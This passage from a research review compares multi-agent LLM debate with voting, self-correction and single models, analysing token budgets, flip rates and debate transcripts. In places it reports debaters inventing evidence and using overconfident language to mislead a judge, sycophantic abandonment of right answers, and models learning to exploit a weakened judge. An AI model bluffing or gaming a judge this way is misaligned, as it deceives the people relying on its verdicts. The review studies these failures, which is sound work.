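When all three votes differed, which Hu and colleagues call *debate-safe* cases, debate corrected 16 answers and made only two correct answers wrong. But the other 31 of the 47 corrections came from questions on which at least two votes agreed, including 17 on which all three votes gave the same wrong answer. Disagreement between votes can't identify those 17, because the votes also agree when all three are right.

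Calling debate "safe" when the votes all differ also needs qualifying. The vote is rarely right in these cases, so debate has few right answers to change to wrong ones. With Ministral, it changed nine of the 18 right answers in this group, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Debate is worth trying here because voting does so badly, but the right answers that voting does find may be no safer than elsewhere.

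A simple rule that started a debate only when all three votes differed scored 1.3 points higher than the best single method with Llama and 1.7 points higher with Ministral, but both differences could be due to chance. Knowing in advance which of the three methods would succeed could have added about 14 points. Hu and colleagues also prompted Llama to give one reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong, then to keep or change the answer. It changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right, so its response did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

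ColMAD's agreement gate relies on the same kind of signal. In Llama's unanimous group, debate corrected about as many answers as it spoiled, so a gate would have avoided 127 debates with almost no effect on accuracy. It would also have left every unanimous mistake uncorrected, though a gate between two different models should let fewer mistakes through.

### One model that thinks for longer

A debate's token budget could also go to one long chain of reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares the two on questions that require several linked facts. It matches *thinking tokens*, the text that a model writes while reasoning, and leaves out prompts and final answers. This favours debate, because the text that debaters reread doesn't count towards the budget.

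In Tran and Kiela's version of debate, two copies of a model answer, criticise each other and pass everything to a third call, which chooses the final answer. With 500 thinking tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% and debate 38.0% across four models and two sets of questions. With only 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and the single model 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because neither method had room for useful reasoning. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single model was either the best system or statistically tied with the best. Tran and Kiela counted systems as tied whenever the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient test.

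Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. At 500 tokens, debate scored 66.0% against the single model's 60.0% on one set, and 43.5% against 39.1% on the other. Tran and Kiela found that a single call to the Gemini models showed much less thinking than its budget allowed, while several calls together showed more. Debate may therefore again have used more tokens than the single model under the same limit.

Tran and Kiela explain the general result with the data processing inequality, which Chen and colleagues used to argue against consensus-seeking debate. It implies that an ideal reader does at least as well with all the material available to a single model as with messages written from that material. Real models can miss facts in a long or noisy text, and Tran and Kiela accept that a group of models may then do better by sorting or checking the material.

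The argument also assumes that the messages depend on the right answer only through information available to the single model. This assumption can fail for mixed pairs, because a second model with different training may add information that is in neither the question nor the first model's memory. Tran and Kiela's debaters were copies of one model, so their experiment doesn't test mixed pairs.

### Thinking against reading

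Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, offer a theory of what reading costs. Each agent has a window of *W* tokens for both reading and writing. The question takes *q* tokens, each message from another agent takes *m*, and fixed instructions take *c*. In a group of *n* agents, each one has this much room to think:

*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*

For GSM8K, *q* = 128, *m* = 320 and *c* = 64. With a window of 2,500 tokens, each of seven agents has 388 tokens for thinking, but each of eight agents has only 68. Nguyen and colleagues measured how one model's accuracy depends on the number of thinking tokens and fitted a curve that stays near zero, rises steeply and then levels off. For Qwen2.5-7B, the curve gives about 83% accuracy with 388 tokens and almost zero with 68, so the debate fails when an eighth agent is added.

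Extra agents do help a vote, but less and less if they make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, *n* agents are worth

*n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1))

independent ones. With Qwen's correlation of about 0.35 on GSM8K, eight agents are worth 2.3 independent votes, and no number of copies can be worth more than 2.9. The best group size balances this shrinking benefit against the lost thinking room. Nguyen and colleagues can estimate it without running a debate, from a single model's accuracy at different lengths and a few independent answers.

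The theory also implies that debate can beat a vote among the same number of agents only if reading other agents' messages adds more accuracy than the lost thinking space takes away. Voters don't read one another's messages, so they keep their whole context window for thinking. In the example with seven agents, reading would have to raise Qwen's best possible accuracy by about five points. With four agents there is plenty of room, so almost any gain would be enough.

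In one experiment, agents had a fixed 2,048 tokens for thinking, and each read one other copy's answer. Accuracy on two tasks rose by 2.3 and 4.1 points for Falcon3-7B and fell by 2.0 and 3.8 points for Qwen. Reading the other answer therefore did not reliably improve accuracy, even when it left the thinking budget unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared ordinary read-and-revise debate with self-consistency across five models, four tasks, seven windows and groups of two to eight. Self-consistency did at least as well in 93% of the 980 settings. By a statistical test, it was clearly better in 57% of settings, and debate was clearly better in 0.5%. Self-consistency averaged 69.3% over all settings and debate 55.0%, but many of those settings had groups far too large for their window. At debate's best group size, self-consistency scored 69.4% and debate 67.8%. In a longer test with Qwen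 on GSM8K, the difference had nearly disappeared at 6,000 tokens and stayed within what chance could explain up to 32,000.

The theory may also explain why Llama debated poorly on GSM8K in the study by Hu and colleagues. The agents there could use up to 192 tokens for a first answer and fewer for each later message. Nguyen and colleagues' curves suggest that small models typically need 140 to 260 tokens to solve such a problem, so the limits may have cut off many solutions.

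Their results conflict with Tran and Kiela's on one point. When they matched generated tokens, debate beat one long chain of reasoning in all four tests, by 0.2 to 9.9 points. But the single model stopped after about 275 tokens on GSM8K and 540 on the harder set, regardless of its token limit. A model trained to reason at length might have used the rest of the budget. Self-consistency gained as much as debate did, so the benefit came from making several attempts rather than from the discussion.

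All of this assumes that reading and thinking share one token limit. If each agent can read its peers without losing room to think, the theory no longer predicts that large groups collapse. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues, which found that discussion outperformed voting under those conditions. Many current models have context windows far larger than a short debate needs, so for them the shared limit is better seen as a spending cap. The tests also used only models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the agents always revised their answers and voted. A ColMAD debate between two models involves much less reading than a discussion among eight.

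### When one model is already good enough

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the best available in late 2026, so it matters whether collaboration becomes more or less useful as models improve. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, using *agents*, models that use tools and act in several steps. They kept prompts, tools and compute budgets the same across 260 configurations and changed only the model and how the agents worked together.

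The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that the best predictor of whether extra agents would help was how well one agent did alone. When a single agent's accuracy was above about 45%, adding agents tended to lower performance. The effect also depended on the task. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from a relative gain of 81% on financial analysis, which is easy to divide up, to a loss of 70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. In the published version, Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted the effect in 94% of validation cases on two programming benchmarks, though they call it a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

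Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found that the rule failed for customer-service agents. They compared one agent with a team of a coordinator, a database agent and a policy adviser, and counted all tokens generated in a conversation toward a single limit. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times its typical number of tokens.

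These teams divide up work, whereas debaters examine the same question, so the results apply to debate only indirectly. The 45% threshold is especially hard to apply to error detection, because a model that guesses between "error" and "no error" is right about half the time and would exceed the threshold without any ability. The more general point, that a single strong model leaves less for others to correct, probably applies to debate too. It fits ColMAD's results on GSM8K, where Qwen was already right about 90% of the time.

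### Which designs shared a budget

| Study | Methods compared | What was equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, other tasks | All three kinds of debate, single models | Calls |
| Chen and colleagues, error detection | ColMAD, self-consistency, voting by two models | Total tokens, and separately calls |
| Hu and colleagues | Critique-and-revise debate, one answer, three votes | Ceiling on generated tokens |
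| Tran and Kiela | Critique debate, single model, other team designs | Limit on thinking tokens |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Consensus-seeking debate, self-consistency, single model | Window for each agent |
| Kim and colleagues | Agent teams, single agent | Compute budget |
| Yang and Shi | Agent team, single agent | Generated tokens |

Only Chen and colleagues compared all three kinds of debate at the same budget, which they measured in calls, and they used two small models. Nguyen and colleagues compared only consensus-seeking debate with single-model methods. The debates studied by Hu and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela are close to that kind, although a final call decides the answer instead of a vote. Their results are good evidence that copies of one model gain little from reading each other's output, but the studies didn't test whether two different models instructed to look for missing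 evidence would gain more.

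## Whether more rounds help or hurt

During a round of discussion, a model may change a wrong answer to a right one (a *helpful flip*) or a right answer to a wrong one (a *harmful flip*). Accuracy rises only when helpful flips outnumber harmful ones. Du and colleagues saw accuracy rise as they added rounds, while Wynn and colleagues often saw it fall.

### The arithmetic of flips

Suppose a model is right with probability *p*. In the next round it abandons a right answer with probability *h* and corrects a wrong one with probability *r*. Its accuracy is then

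*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

A model that has 80 of 100 questions right will lose 4 of its right answers if *h*, the chance that a right answer becomes wrong, is 5%. It will correct 3 of its 20 wrong answers if *r*, the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, is 15%. Accuracy then falls to 79%, even though *r* is three times *h*, because the model started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

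The change in accuracy is *r* − *p*(*r* + *h*), so another round helps only if

*p* < *r* / (*r* + *h*)

A model that is right half the time gains whenever *r* is larger than *h*. At 80% accuracy, *r* must be more than four times *h*, and at 95%, more than 19 times.

If the rates stay the same, accuracy settles at *r* / (*r* + *h*), which is 75% in this example, wherever it starts. Each round multiplies the gap between the current accuracy and that level by 1 − *r* − *h*, or 0.8 here. A model that starts at 80% goes to 79% and then 78.2%, while one that starts at 40% goes to 47% and then 52.6%. The same flip rates can therefore make debate look harmful on an easy test and helpful on a hard one.

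In real debates the rates change from round to round. The formula also describes one model's answers, and a vote among several models can behave differently.

### Extra thinking or extra talk

A debater that revises its answer has read other models' arguments, but it has also had a second look at the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, set out to separate the two. They used teams of ten copies of one model. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice, and the most common final answer won. They compared three kinds of revision:

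- In debate, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, short reasons and stated confidence.
- In *isolated self-correction*, each copy saw only its own previous answer.
- In a third condition, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems. This checks whether a longer prompt has an effect whatever it contains.

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tests were GSM-Hard, which has school word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which has multiple-choice questions on physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 of the word problems, and every other pairing of model and test used 100 questions. Each experiment ran three times. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

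| | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Qwen's score rose from 25.6% to 58.8% with debate, but it is hard to credit the improvement to what the other copies said about the problem. In the controls, the copies did slightly better when they worked alone, and better still when they read reasoning about other problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that some arithmetic steps in the unrelated reasoning may have been useful.

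The opening prompt may explain part of the improvement, because it limited the first answer to four lines. A single copy of Llama, given more space and told to check its work, scored 40.0% on GSM-Hard with about 1,100 tokens, while ten copies in debate scored 39.3% with about 17,800. With the longer prompt, though, Ministral's score on the same problems dropped to 18.7%.

Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows, although it used two to three and a half times as many tokens. But for Llama, chance could explain the difference on both tests, and for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, debate was ahead by one point in one of the three runs. At a higher sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied, Qwen's self-correction score on MMLU-Hard fell to 60.0%, and debate scored 61.7%. The evidence that debate added no reliable benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it usually does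 harm.

Reading fewer messages made little difference either. Qwen scored 59.7% on GSM-Hard when each copy read messages from two others, and 58.8% when each read messages from all nine others.

### The worst case, round by round

Ministral on GSM-Hard is the exception, because debate lowered its accuracy by too much to be due to chance. A vote among the first answers was right 27.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 18.3% after one round of debate and was 20.7% after the second. Under self-correction, it rose in both rounds and ended at 48.3%.

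Copies with a right answer abandoned it 55.5% of the time in the first round of debate and 70.0% of the time in the second. In 100 of the 300 attempts across the three runs, self-correction solved the problem and debate did not. In 56 of those 100, most of the copies had been right before they read one another's answers.

Bertalanič and Fortuna remark that Ministral's losses were largely a measurement artefact, but their evidence comes from an earlier run on MMLU-Hard. With a limit of 350 tokens per message, 82% of Ministral's final messages in debate were cut off before stating an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens narrowed the gap between debate and self-correction from 26 points to 3. On GSM-Hard, fewer than 1% of the answers were unreadable, so the artefact can't explain the fall there. Ministral also did much worse when given unrelated reasoning than with self-correction, which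 suggests that any outside text in the prompt disturbed its arithmetic.

### When members improve and the vote does not

The team scores hide something that favours debate. In three of the six cases, the average copy was more accurate after debate than after self-correction, yet the vote came out lower:

| | Debate: average copy | Debate: vote | Self-correction: average copy | Self-correction: vote |
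|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 36.9 | 39.3 | 32.2 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 43.8 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 47.7 |

The vote added between one and three points after debate, and between five and nine after self-correction. A vote corrects mistakes that the members don't share, and by the end of a discussion they share most of their mistakes. So discussion helped these copies a little, but it reduced the vote's benefit by more. For someone who reads only one model's final answer, debate would have been slightly better than self-correction in these three cases, though it would have taken much more compute.

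### Measured flip rates

Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often copies changed their answers in the last round of debate, so we can test the formula on their data.

| | Harmful rate *h* | Helpful rate *r* | Settling level | Average copy after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 6.9 | 18.8 | 73 | 56 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 70.0 | 10.7 | 13 | 14 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 10.9 | 8.0 | 42 | 37 |
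| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 12.9 | 18.9 | 59 | 60 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 14.8 | 17.7 | 54 | 59 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 21.4 | 15.8 | 42 | 44 |

In three of the six cases, accuracy was already within two points of the level where these rates would hold it steady, and in two more it was about five points away. Only Qwen on GSM-Hard still had much room to improve. Llama on GSM-Hard shows the reverse of the opening example. Its harmful rate was higher than its helpful rate, but its accuracy could still rise slowly because most of its answers were wrong.

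The table also shows that the round brought Qwen no net gain on MMLU-Hard, contrary to one of the study's conclusions. About 60% of the copies were right before that round, so out of every hundred answers, roughly 7.7 changed from right to wrong and 7.6 from wrong to right. Bertalanič and Fortuna call the individual changes constructive because 18.9% of wrong answers became right, while only 12.9% of right answers became wrong. They infer that the vote must have lost the gain, but those percentages apply to groups of different sizes.

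### Larger models and reasoning models

In a smaller test on GSM-Hard, the same researchers tried a larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters. Debate scored 58.6% and self-correction 63.0%. The second round of debate changed none of the teams' answers.

Results were more encouraging for Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length. On MMLU-Hard, a vote among its first answers scored 86%, self-correction 87% and debate 90%. Helpful flips made up 3.3% of all answers in the first round and 1.5% in the second, while harmful ones made up 0.6% and 0.3%. The net gain over both rounds was 3.9 percentage points, almost exactly the 4-point rise from the first vote to debate.

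A single copy of this model was right 85% of the time, so debate could raise accuracy only if the model was about six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. In the first round it was about thirty times as likely. A highly accurate model can therefore still gain from debate if it rarely abandons right answers. However, the test was a single run of 100 questions, so the improvement is only four questions, and on GSM-Hard the same model got one fewer question right with debate.

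### Two rounds with three models

Wynn and colleagues ran two rounds of discussion in groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B. They tried ten combinations on three tests, with 100 questions and five runs for each, and compared votes taken before and after the discussion.

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons and rose in nine. The largest loss was on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral copies dropped from 40.0% to 28.0%. The largest gain was also on MMLU, where a group with one copy of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Even after that gain, the group scored far below its best member, GPT-4o-mini, which scored 82.6% alone.

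The effect of discussion varied by task. It lowered accuracy for all ten groups on CommonSenseQA but raised it for six of the ten on GSM8K's word problems. One CommonSenseQA item asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation of doing, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". A model can defend any of these, and no calculation would settle which is right. With a word problem, a reader can redo the arithmetic and find the faulty step. But Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard shows that a model may not check the work even when it can be checked.

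Wynn and colleagues also tried to reduce harmful flips by changing the instructions. They told the models that each correct answer would earn a payoff and that their goal was to maximise the total. The models abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Truth-seeking designs may therefore gain very little from asking for correctness in general terms. ColMAD's instructions are much more specific, requiring the debater to name tests and apply them to both sides.

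### More rounds or more participants

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested debate methods on 13 sets of questions, six of which include images. They varied the number of rounds for Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics and for a Qwen vision-language model on visual mathematics. As they added rounds, accuracy fluctuated or levelled off, and on the competition problems it declined slightly after the first few. They connect this to the martingale result, in which discussion among copies of a model leaves average accuracy unchanged.

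Adding participants looked more useful:

| Number of models | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 53.4 | 55.8 | 53.4 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| Visual mathematics | 66.6 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Each figure comes from 500 questions, so differences of two or three points may be noise. The trend is upwards, but the extra participants seem to have helped mainly by adding votes, not through discussion. In Li and colleagues' baseline, a plain vote among five independent answers scored 56.8% on the competition problems and 67.0% on the visual ones, practically the same as a debate among five.

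### Where discussion did help

On puzzles that combine text and images, Li and colleagues found that debate beat a vote among five answers for four of their five models, usually by about three points. They highlight a much larger improvement over a single answer for the model InternVL3-14B, from 40.2% to 54.2%. The 54.2% is probably a misprint for 45.2%, because the average they give for that model across six tasks works out only with the lower score. If so, debate gained five points over a single answer and two points over voting.

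*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of small models on stories about social etiquette in 75 countries. The models judged whether a character had behaved acceptably, exchanged feedback once and answered again. In 19 of 21 pairs, both models did better after debate than with a single answer. Both did better than with self-reflection, in which a model criticises its own answer, in only nine pairs. Llama-3 and Gemma-2 were among the pairs with clearer gains over self-reflection. Llama-3 scored 66.5% after debate, compared with 65.7% after self-reflection, and Gemma-2 scored 76.7%, compared with 72.5%.

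When the two models still disagreed, a larger model acted as judge and decided the answer. With this judge, debate beat self-reflection for 20 of the 21 pairs of models. But the judge scored 79.2% when it answered alone, and only two pairs matched that score by debating, so most users with access to the judge could have skipped the debate.

Debate also helped on a task where a program checks part of the work. In *optimisation modelling*, a language model turns a description of a problem, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost, into equations and computer code. A *solver* then runs the code and calculates the best plan. In *From Soliloquy to Agora*, Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026) had teams built on different language models produce complete solutions and debate their differences. They found that debate had an advantage over letting a judge choose among the finished solutions. In some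 cases every team began with a faulty formulation of the problem and the debate still produced a correct one, which a vote among the first attempts could not have done.

The solver gives the debaters results that don't depend on how well anyone argues. If one team finds a cost of 900 and another a cost of 1,100, the difference is a reason to check for a missing or mistaken constraint. But the solver doesn't check whether the equations match the original description, so two teams that omit the same constraint will agree on a wrong cost.

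### Whether mixing models makes rounds worthwhile

Lin and colleagues' teams also combined different models, which may have contributed to their result. A partner that knows different facts should raise the helpful flip rate, but the evidence from ordinary discussion is mixed.

Li and colleagues compared groups of different small models with groups of copies of a single model. On text tasks, the mixed groups averaged 72.9% in the ordinary read-and-revise debate, the same as the best group of copies, while the worst group of copies scored 63.6%. Mixing therefore protected against choosing a poor model but gave no gain over copies of the best one.

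Bertalanič and Fortuna tested two mixed teams on both of their tests, and self-correction beat debate in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, debate won by 12 points: a team of Llama and Ministral copies scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50.0% with self-correction, although both models had done poorly when debating copies of themselves. At least one member was right on 54% of the problems before the debate and on 67% afterwards, so the discussion seems to have produced right answers that nobody had at the start.

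This result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because something besides the mix may have differed between the mixed and unmixed experiments. In the team of Qwen and Llama copies, at least one of the ten first answers was right on only 19.3% of the GSM-Hard problems. A single Qwen copy got 25.6% right in the main experiment, and adding nine more answers cannot lower the chance that at least one is right. The comparison between debate and self-correction within the same mixed team is safer, because both started from the same answers.

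### Rounds in the three designs

Wynn, Bertalanič and Li's groups studied consensus-seeking discussions round by round. Chen's group varied the number of rounds in truth-seeking and competitive debate. Scores stayed roughly level in ColMAD, the truth-seeking design, but declined in competitive debate. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to a build-up of uninformative messages, though these can lower accuracy only if the judge believes some of them.

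The agreement gate may account for part of ColMAD's stability. ColMAD's debaters keep their assigned answers, so a longer debate can change only the judge's verdict, and the gate limits debate to items on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 30% of items and a longer debate makes the judge ten percentage points less accurate on those, overall accuracy drops by three points. The competitive debates had no gate, so the same loss could affect every item and lower overall accuracy by the full ten points.

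A flat line also means that the extra rounds did not help, even though the debaters begin replying to each other in the second round. Apparently the judge already had most of the information it needed after the first round, or the debaters found nothing new after that.

Rebuttals also added little in Elasky and colleagues' proposer-critic debates when the team tested the parts of the format separately. A judge can immediately check an objection such as "this code fails on an empty list", and a second speech about it may only repeat the point. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' training runs with a weakened judge are a partial exception. Rebuttals helped there, perhaps because the players were learning to exploit the judge and being able to reply protected against a dishonest critic.

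### Deciding when to stop

If most of the benefit comes in the first round, a program can save money by ending a debate early. With *adaptive stopping*, the program decides after each round whether another is worthwhile, instead of running a fixed number.

The usual signal to stop is agreement, which both Disagreement Resolution and ColMAD's gate use. Lin and colleagues apply a stricter version, in which the debate continues until the teams agree on results that the solver has calculated or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. Hu, Tan and colleagues instead stop when the pattern of answers hardly changes from one round to the next.

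Stability is a good guide to whether another round would change the answer, but not to whether the answer is right. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, stopping debates after one round would have given exactly the same answers as running the second, using roughly two fifths fewer tokens. But only 58.6% of those answers were right, even though almost all the copies of the model agreed with one another. No stopping rule based on their agreement could have matched the 63.0% accuracy that self-correction reached.

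A stopping rule can prevent harmful flips only if it ends the debate before they happen. A developer can measure *p*, *h* and *r* in the first round on a sample of questions with known answers, and run further rounds only if *p* is below *r* / (*r* + *h*). The sample has to be fairly large. With 200 questions and 80% accuracy, the estimate of *r* rests on only 40 wrong answers. If six of them are corrected, the estimate is 15%, but the true rate could easily be 5% or 25%. If *h* is 5%, another round helps only when *r* is above 20%, so the developer still wouldn't know whether to run one.

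## What the transcripts show

Accuracy scores don't show whether debaters follow their instructions. A truth-seeking debate can score well because two models happened to make different mistakes, even if neither searched hard for evidence. Several research groups have therefore studied the debaters' messages, often using a language model to read them.

### Invented evidence, overconfidence and copying

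Chen and colleagues coded transcripts from their error-detection experiments for three faults. A debater invents evidence when it misstates what the task requires. It is overconfident when it uses forceful language to mislead the judge, for example by calling a response "fundamentally flawed". It is redundant when it nearly copies the other debater's argument instead of checking it. Invented evidence and overconfidence were the main faults in competitive debate, while redundancy was the main fault in consensus-seeking debate. ColMAD debaters showed less of all three, though they still made some overconfident claims.

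For items on which the two models disagreed, a rater also marked claims as supported or contradicted. ColMAD had the largest share of supported claims. It also had the most supported claims per item that could each settle the verdict alone. Competitive debate had the largest share of contradicted claims. When consensus-seeking debaters settled a disagreement, the outcome depended little on which of them was right.

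These patterns fit the theory that debaters told to win will bluff, but some of them have a simpler explanation. On every disputed item, one debater starts with the wrong label, and a competitive debater has to defend it to the end, which is hard to do without saying something false. A ColMAD debater can concede points, so it needs fewer false claims. ColMAD's prompt also asks for a scholarly tone, quotations and an admission of one possible weakness, so less bluster may show only that the models followed style instructions.

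### Who rated the transcripts

Chen and colleagues say only that an "independent rater" rated the claims, without specifying whether this was a person or a model, and they don't say who coded the three faults. In a separate test, they used a language model to compare the debates' explanations with the benchmark's reference explanations. By that measure, ColMAD's explanations matched the reference more closely than those from competitive debate.

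An AI rater has to do much the same work as the debaters, so if it overlooks the same requirement they did, it will mark a false claim as supported. Format could also affect its ratings. A ColMAD message lists tests and results, unlike an ordinary competitive speech, and a rater biased toward orderly lists could treat that layout as evidence.

Simple counts avoid this problem but capture less. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, counted a message as a reply to a peer if it named another agent and included a word such as "agree" or "challenge". Anyone can reproduce that count, but "I agree with Agent B" counts the same as a careful rebuttal. The agents also used more similar wording when they could read each other's messages. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the loss of variety may have been harmless.

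Errors marked by people provide a firmer standard. For the maths-problem task, Chen and colleagues measured what percentage of those errors each method found, using Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1.

| Kind of error | Llama alone | DeepSeek-R1 alone | Competitive | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number format | 17.6 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 44.1 |
| Required phrase | 50.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable | 30.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
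| Missing content | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 28.6 |
| Calculation error | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

The ColMAD paper concludes that ColMAD found more errors than either model alone, but it tied with DeepSeek-R1 in three of the five rows. The percentages are consistent with groups of 34, 12, 10, 7 and 2 errors. If those are the group sizes, ColMAD identified 29 of the 65 errors, DeepSeek-R1 26 and competitive debate 23.

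ColMAD's verdicts look much better than its explanations. Its F1 and F2 scores for this pair and task imply that it flagged 84 of the 87 faulty responses, yet it identified fewer than half of the errors that human annotators had marked. It also flagged 34 of the 53 sound responses. In some transcripts, ColMAD may have named a real fault that the annotators missed, but it probably reached many of its correct "error" verdicts for the wrong reason.

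### Wrong majorities in logic puzzles

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, chose puzzles in which they could track every change in a model's answers. Each character in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. A team of models, usually three, works out each character's role from the characters' statements. Each model first assigns all the roles on its own. The team then discusses one character at a time, and after each discussion every model can revise its answer for that character. A majority vote decides each role, and a supervisor model such as GPT-5 breaks ties.

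Teams solved far more puzzles after discussion (with four characters, the share rose from 17% to 69%), but there was no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion. The records of how individual models changed their answers are more informative. Models that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time, GPT-5-mini 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 3.6% in one of its teams.

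Wu and colleagues attribute these low rates to pressure from the majority. But by the paper's own labels, these models were in the majority that was wrong, so they had made the mistake before anyone could pressure them. The puzzle may have been too hard for them. A model that disagrees with its two teammates is a better test of conformity. Models in that position were more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they just followed the majority.

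Teams rarely overturned a wrong majority, but doing so was the change most strongly associated with higher final accuracy, especially in larger puzzles. This is partly because changing the majority changes the team's answer, while changing one dissenter's mind often doesn't. Teams that began without a clear majority finished about 8.5 percentage points more accurate than otherwise similar teams. Early disagreement may have given them something useful to discuss, though the supervisor's tie-breaking could also have helped.

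To find out which reasoning led to improvement, Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of arguments from 1 to 4. Models that followed highly rated arguments were right more than 90% of the time, while most models that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. This is weaker evidence that sound reasoning led to improvement than it seems. If DeepSeek-R1 could solve the puzzle, it would probably rate arguments for the right answer higher, and a model that followed those arguments would end up right.

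They also report what they call a strong model paradox. On puzzles with eight characters, teammates who received a highly rated argument from GPT-5-mini were right 80% of the time, while those who received one from the weaker GPT-4.1-mini were right 93% of the time. They suggest that weak models fail to recognise good arguments. But the two models were on different teams, and GPT-4.1-mini's teammates included the strong Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could explain the difference.

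### Agreeable and combative debaters

*Sycophancy* usually means a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, looked for it between debaters. They counted how often debaters who first disagreed, with at least one of them right, failed to agree unanimously on the right answer by the end. On CommonsenseQA, pairs failed 80% to 86% of the time after five rounds. These failures include pairs that still disagreed, so the rate doesn't measure how often the debater with the right answer gave in.

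GPT-5-mini then scored each debater from 0 to 100 for echoing others without independent reasoning. The score correlated at 0.90 with how often a debater abandoned a right answer. Some correlation was almost inevitable, because GPT-5-mini's instructions were to look for answers that changed to match someone else's.

Yao and colleagues tested the idea more directly by giving debaters one of eight personas, ranging from a combative "troublemaker" to an agreeable "peacemaker". Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA, depending on their personas, and did worst when both were peacemakers. Qwen paired with Llama 3.3 70B scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and did best when both were troublemakers.

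They recommend combining agreeable and combative debaters, because such mixtures came first in several other settings. However, they picked the best of 45 or 81 combinations on the same questions they used to report its score, so luck probably inflated the gains. Qwen alone scored 85.5% on CommonsenseQA, higher than any of these pairs. Pairing two very agreeable debaters seems to be a bad choice, but adjusting debaters' personalities did little to make the debates worthwhile.

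### Who changes whose mind

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies of Llama 3.1 70B with a group in which gpt-oss-120b replaced one copy. The groups worked on hard competition mathematics. The table shows what happened to answers in the first round of revision.

| Per cent of answers | Three copies | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
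| Changed | 12.3 | 42.2 |
| Changed to a right answer | 1.3 | 27.3 |
| Changed to a wrong answer | 11.0 | 14.8 |

In the group of copies, 89% of the changes led to a wrong answer, compared with 35% in the mixed group. Nilayam and colleagues call any change to a wrong answer harmful, even from one wrong answer to another, which is a broader category than harmful flips. The harmful share also fell when they added a different model to a group of GPT-4.1 copies (from 74% to 59%) and to a group of small models (from 84% to 75%).

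Copies of one model often agree from the start, so they have little reason to revise their answers. Adding a different model gives them more disagreement to consider, but that model may also be better at the task. The study doesn't test a different model of equal ability, which would separate these effects. When the added model deliberately argued for a wrong answer, the other models changed their answers about as often, but mostly for the worse.

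### Facts that only one debater knows

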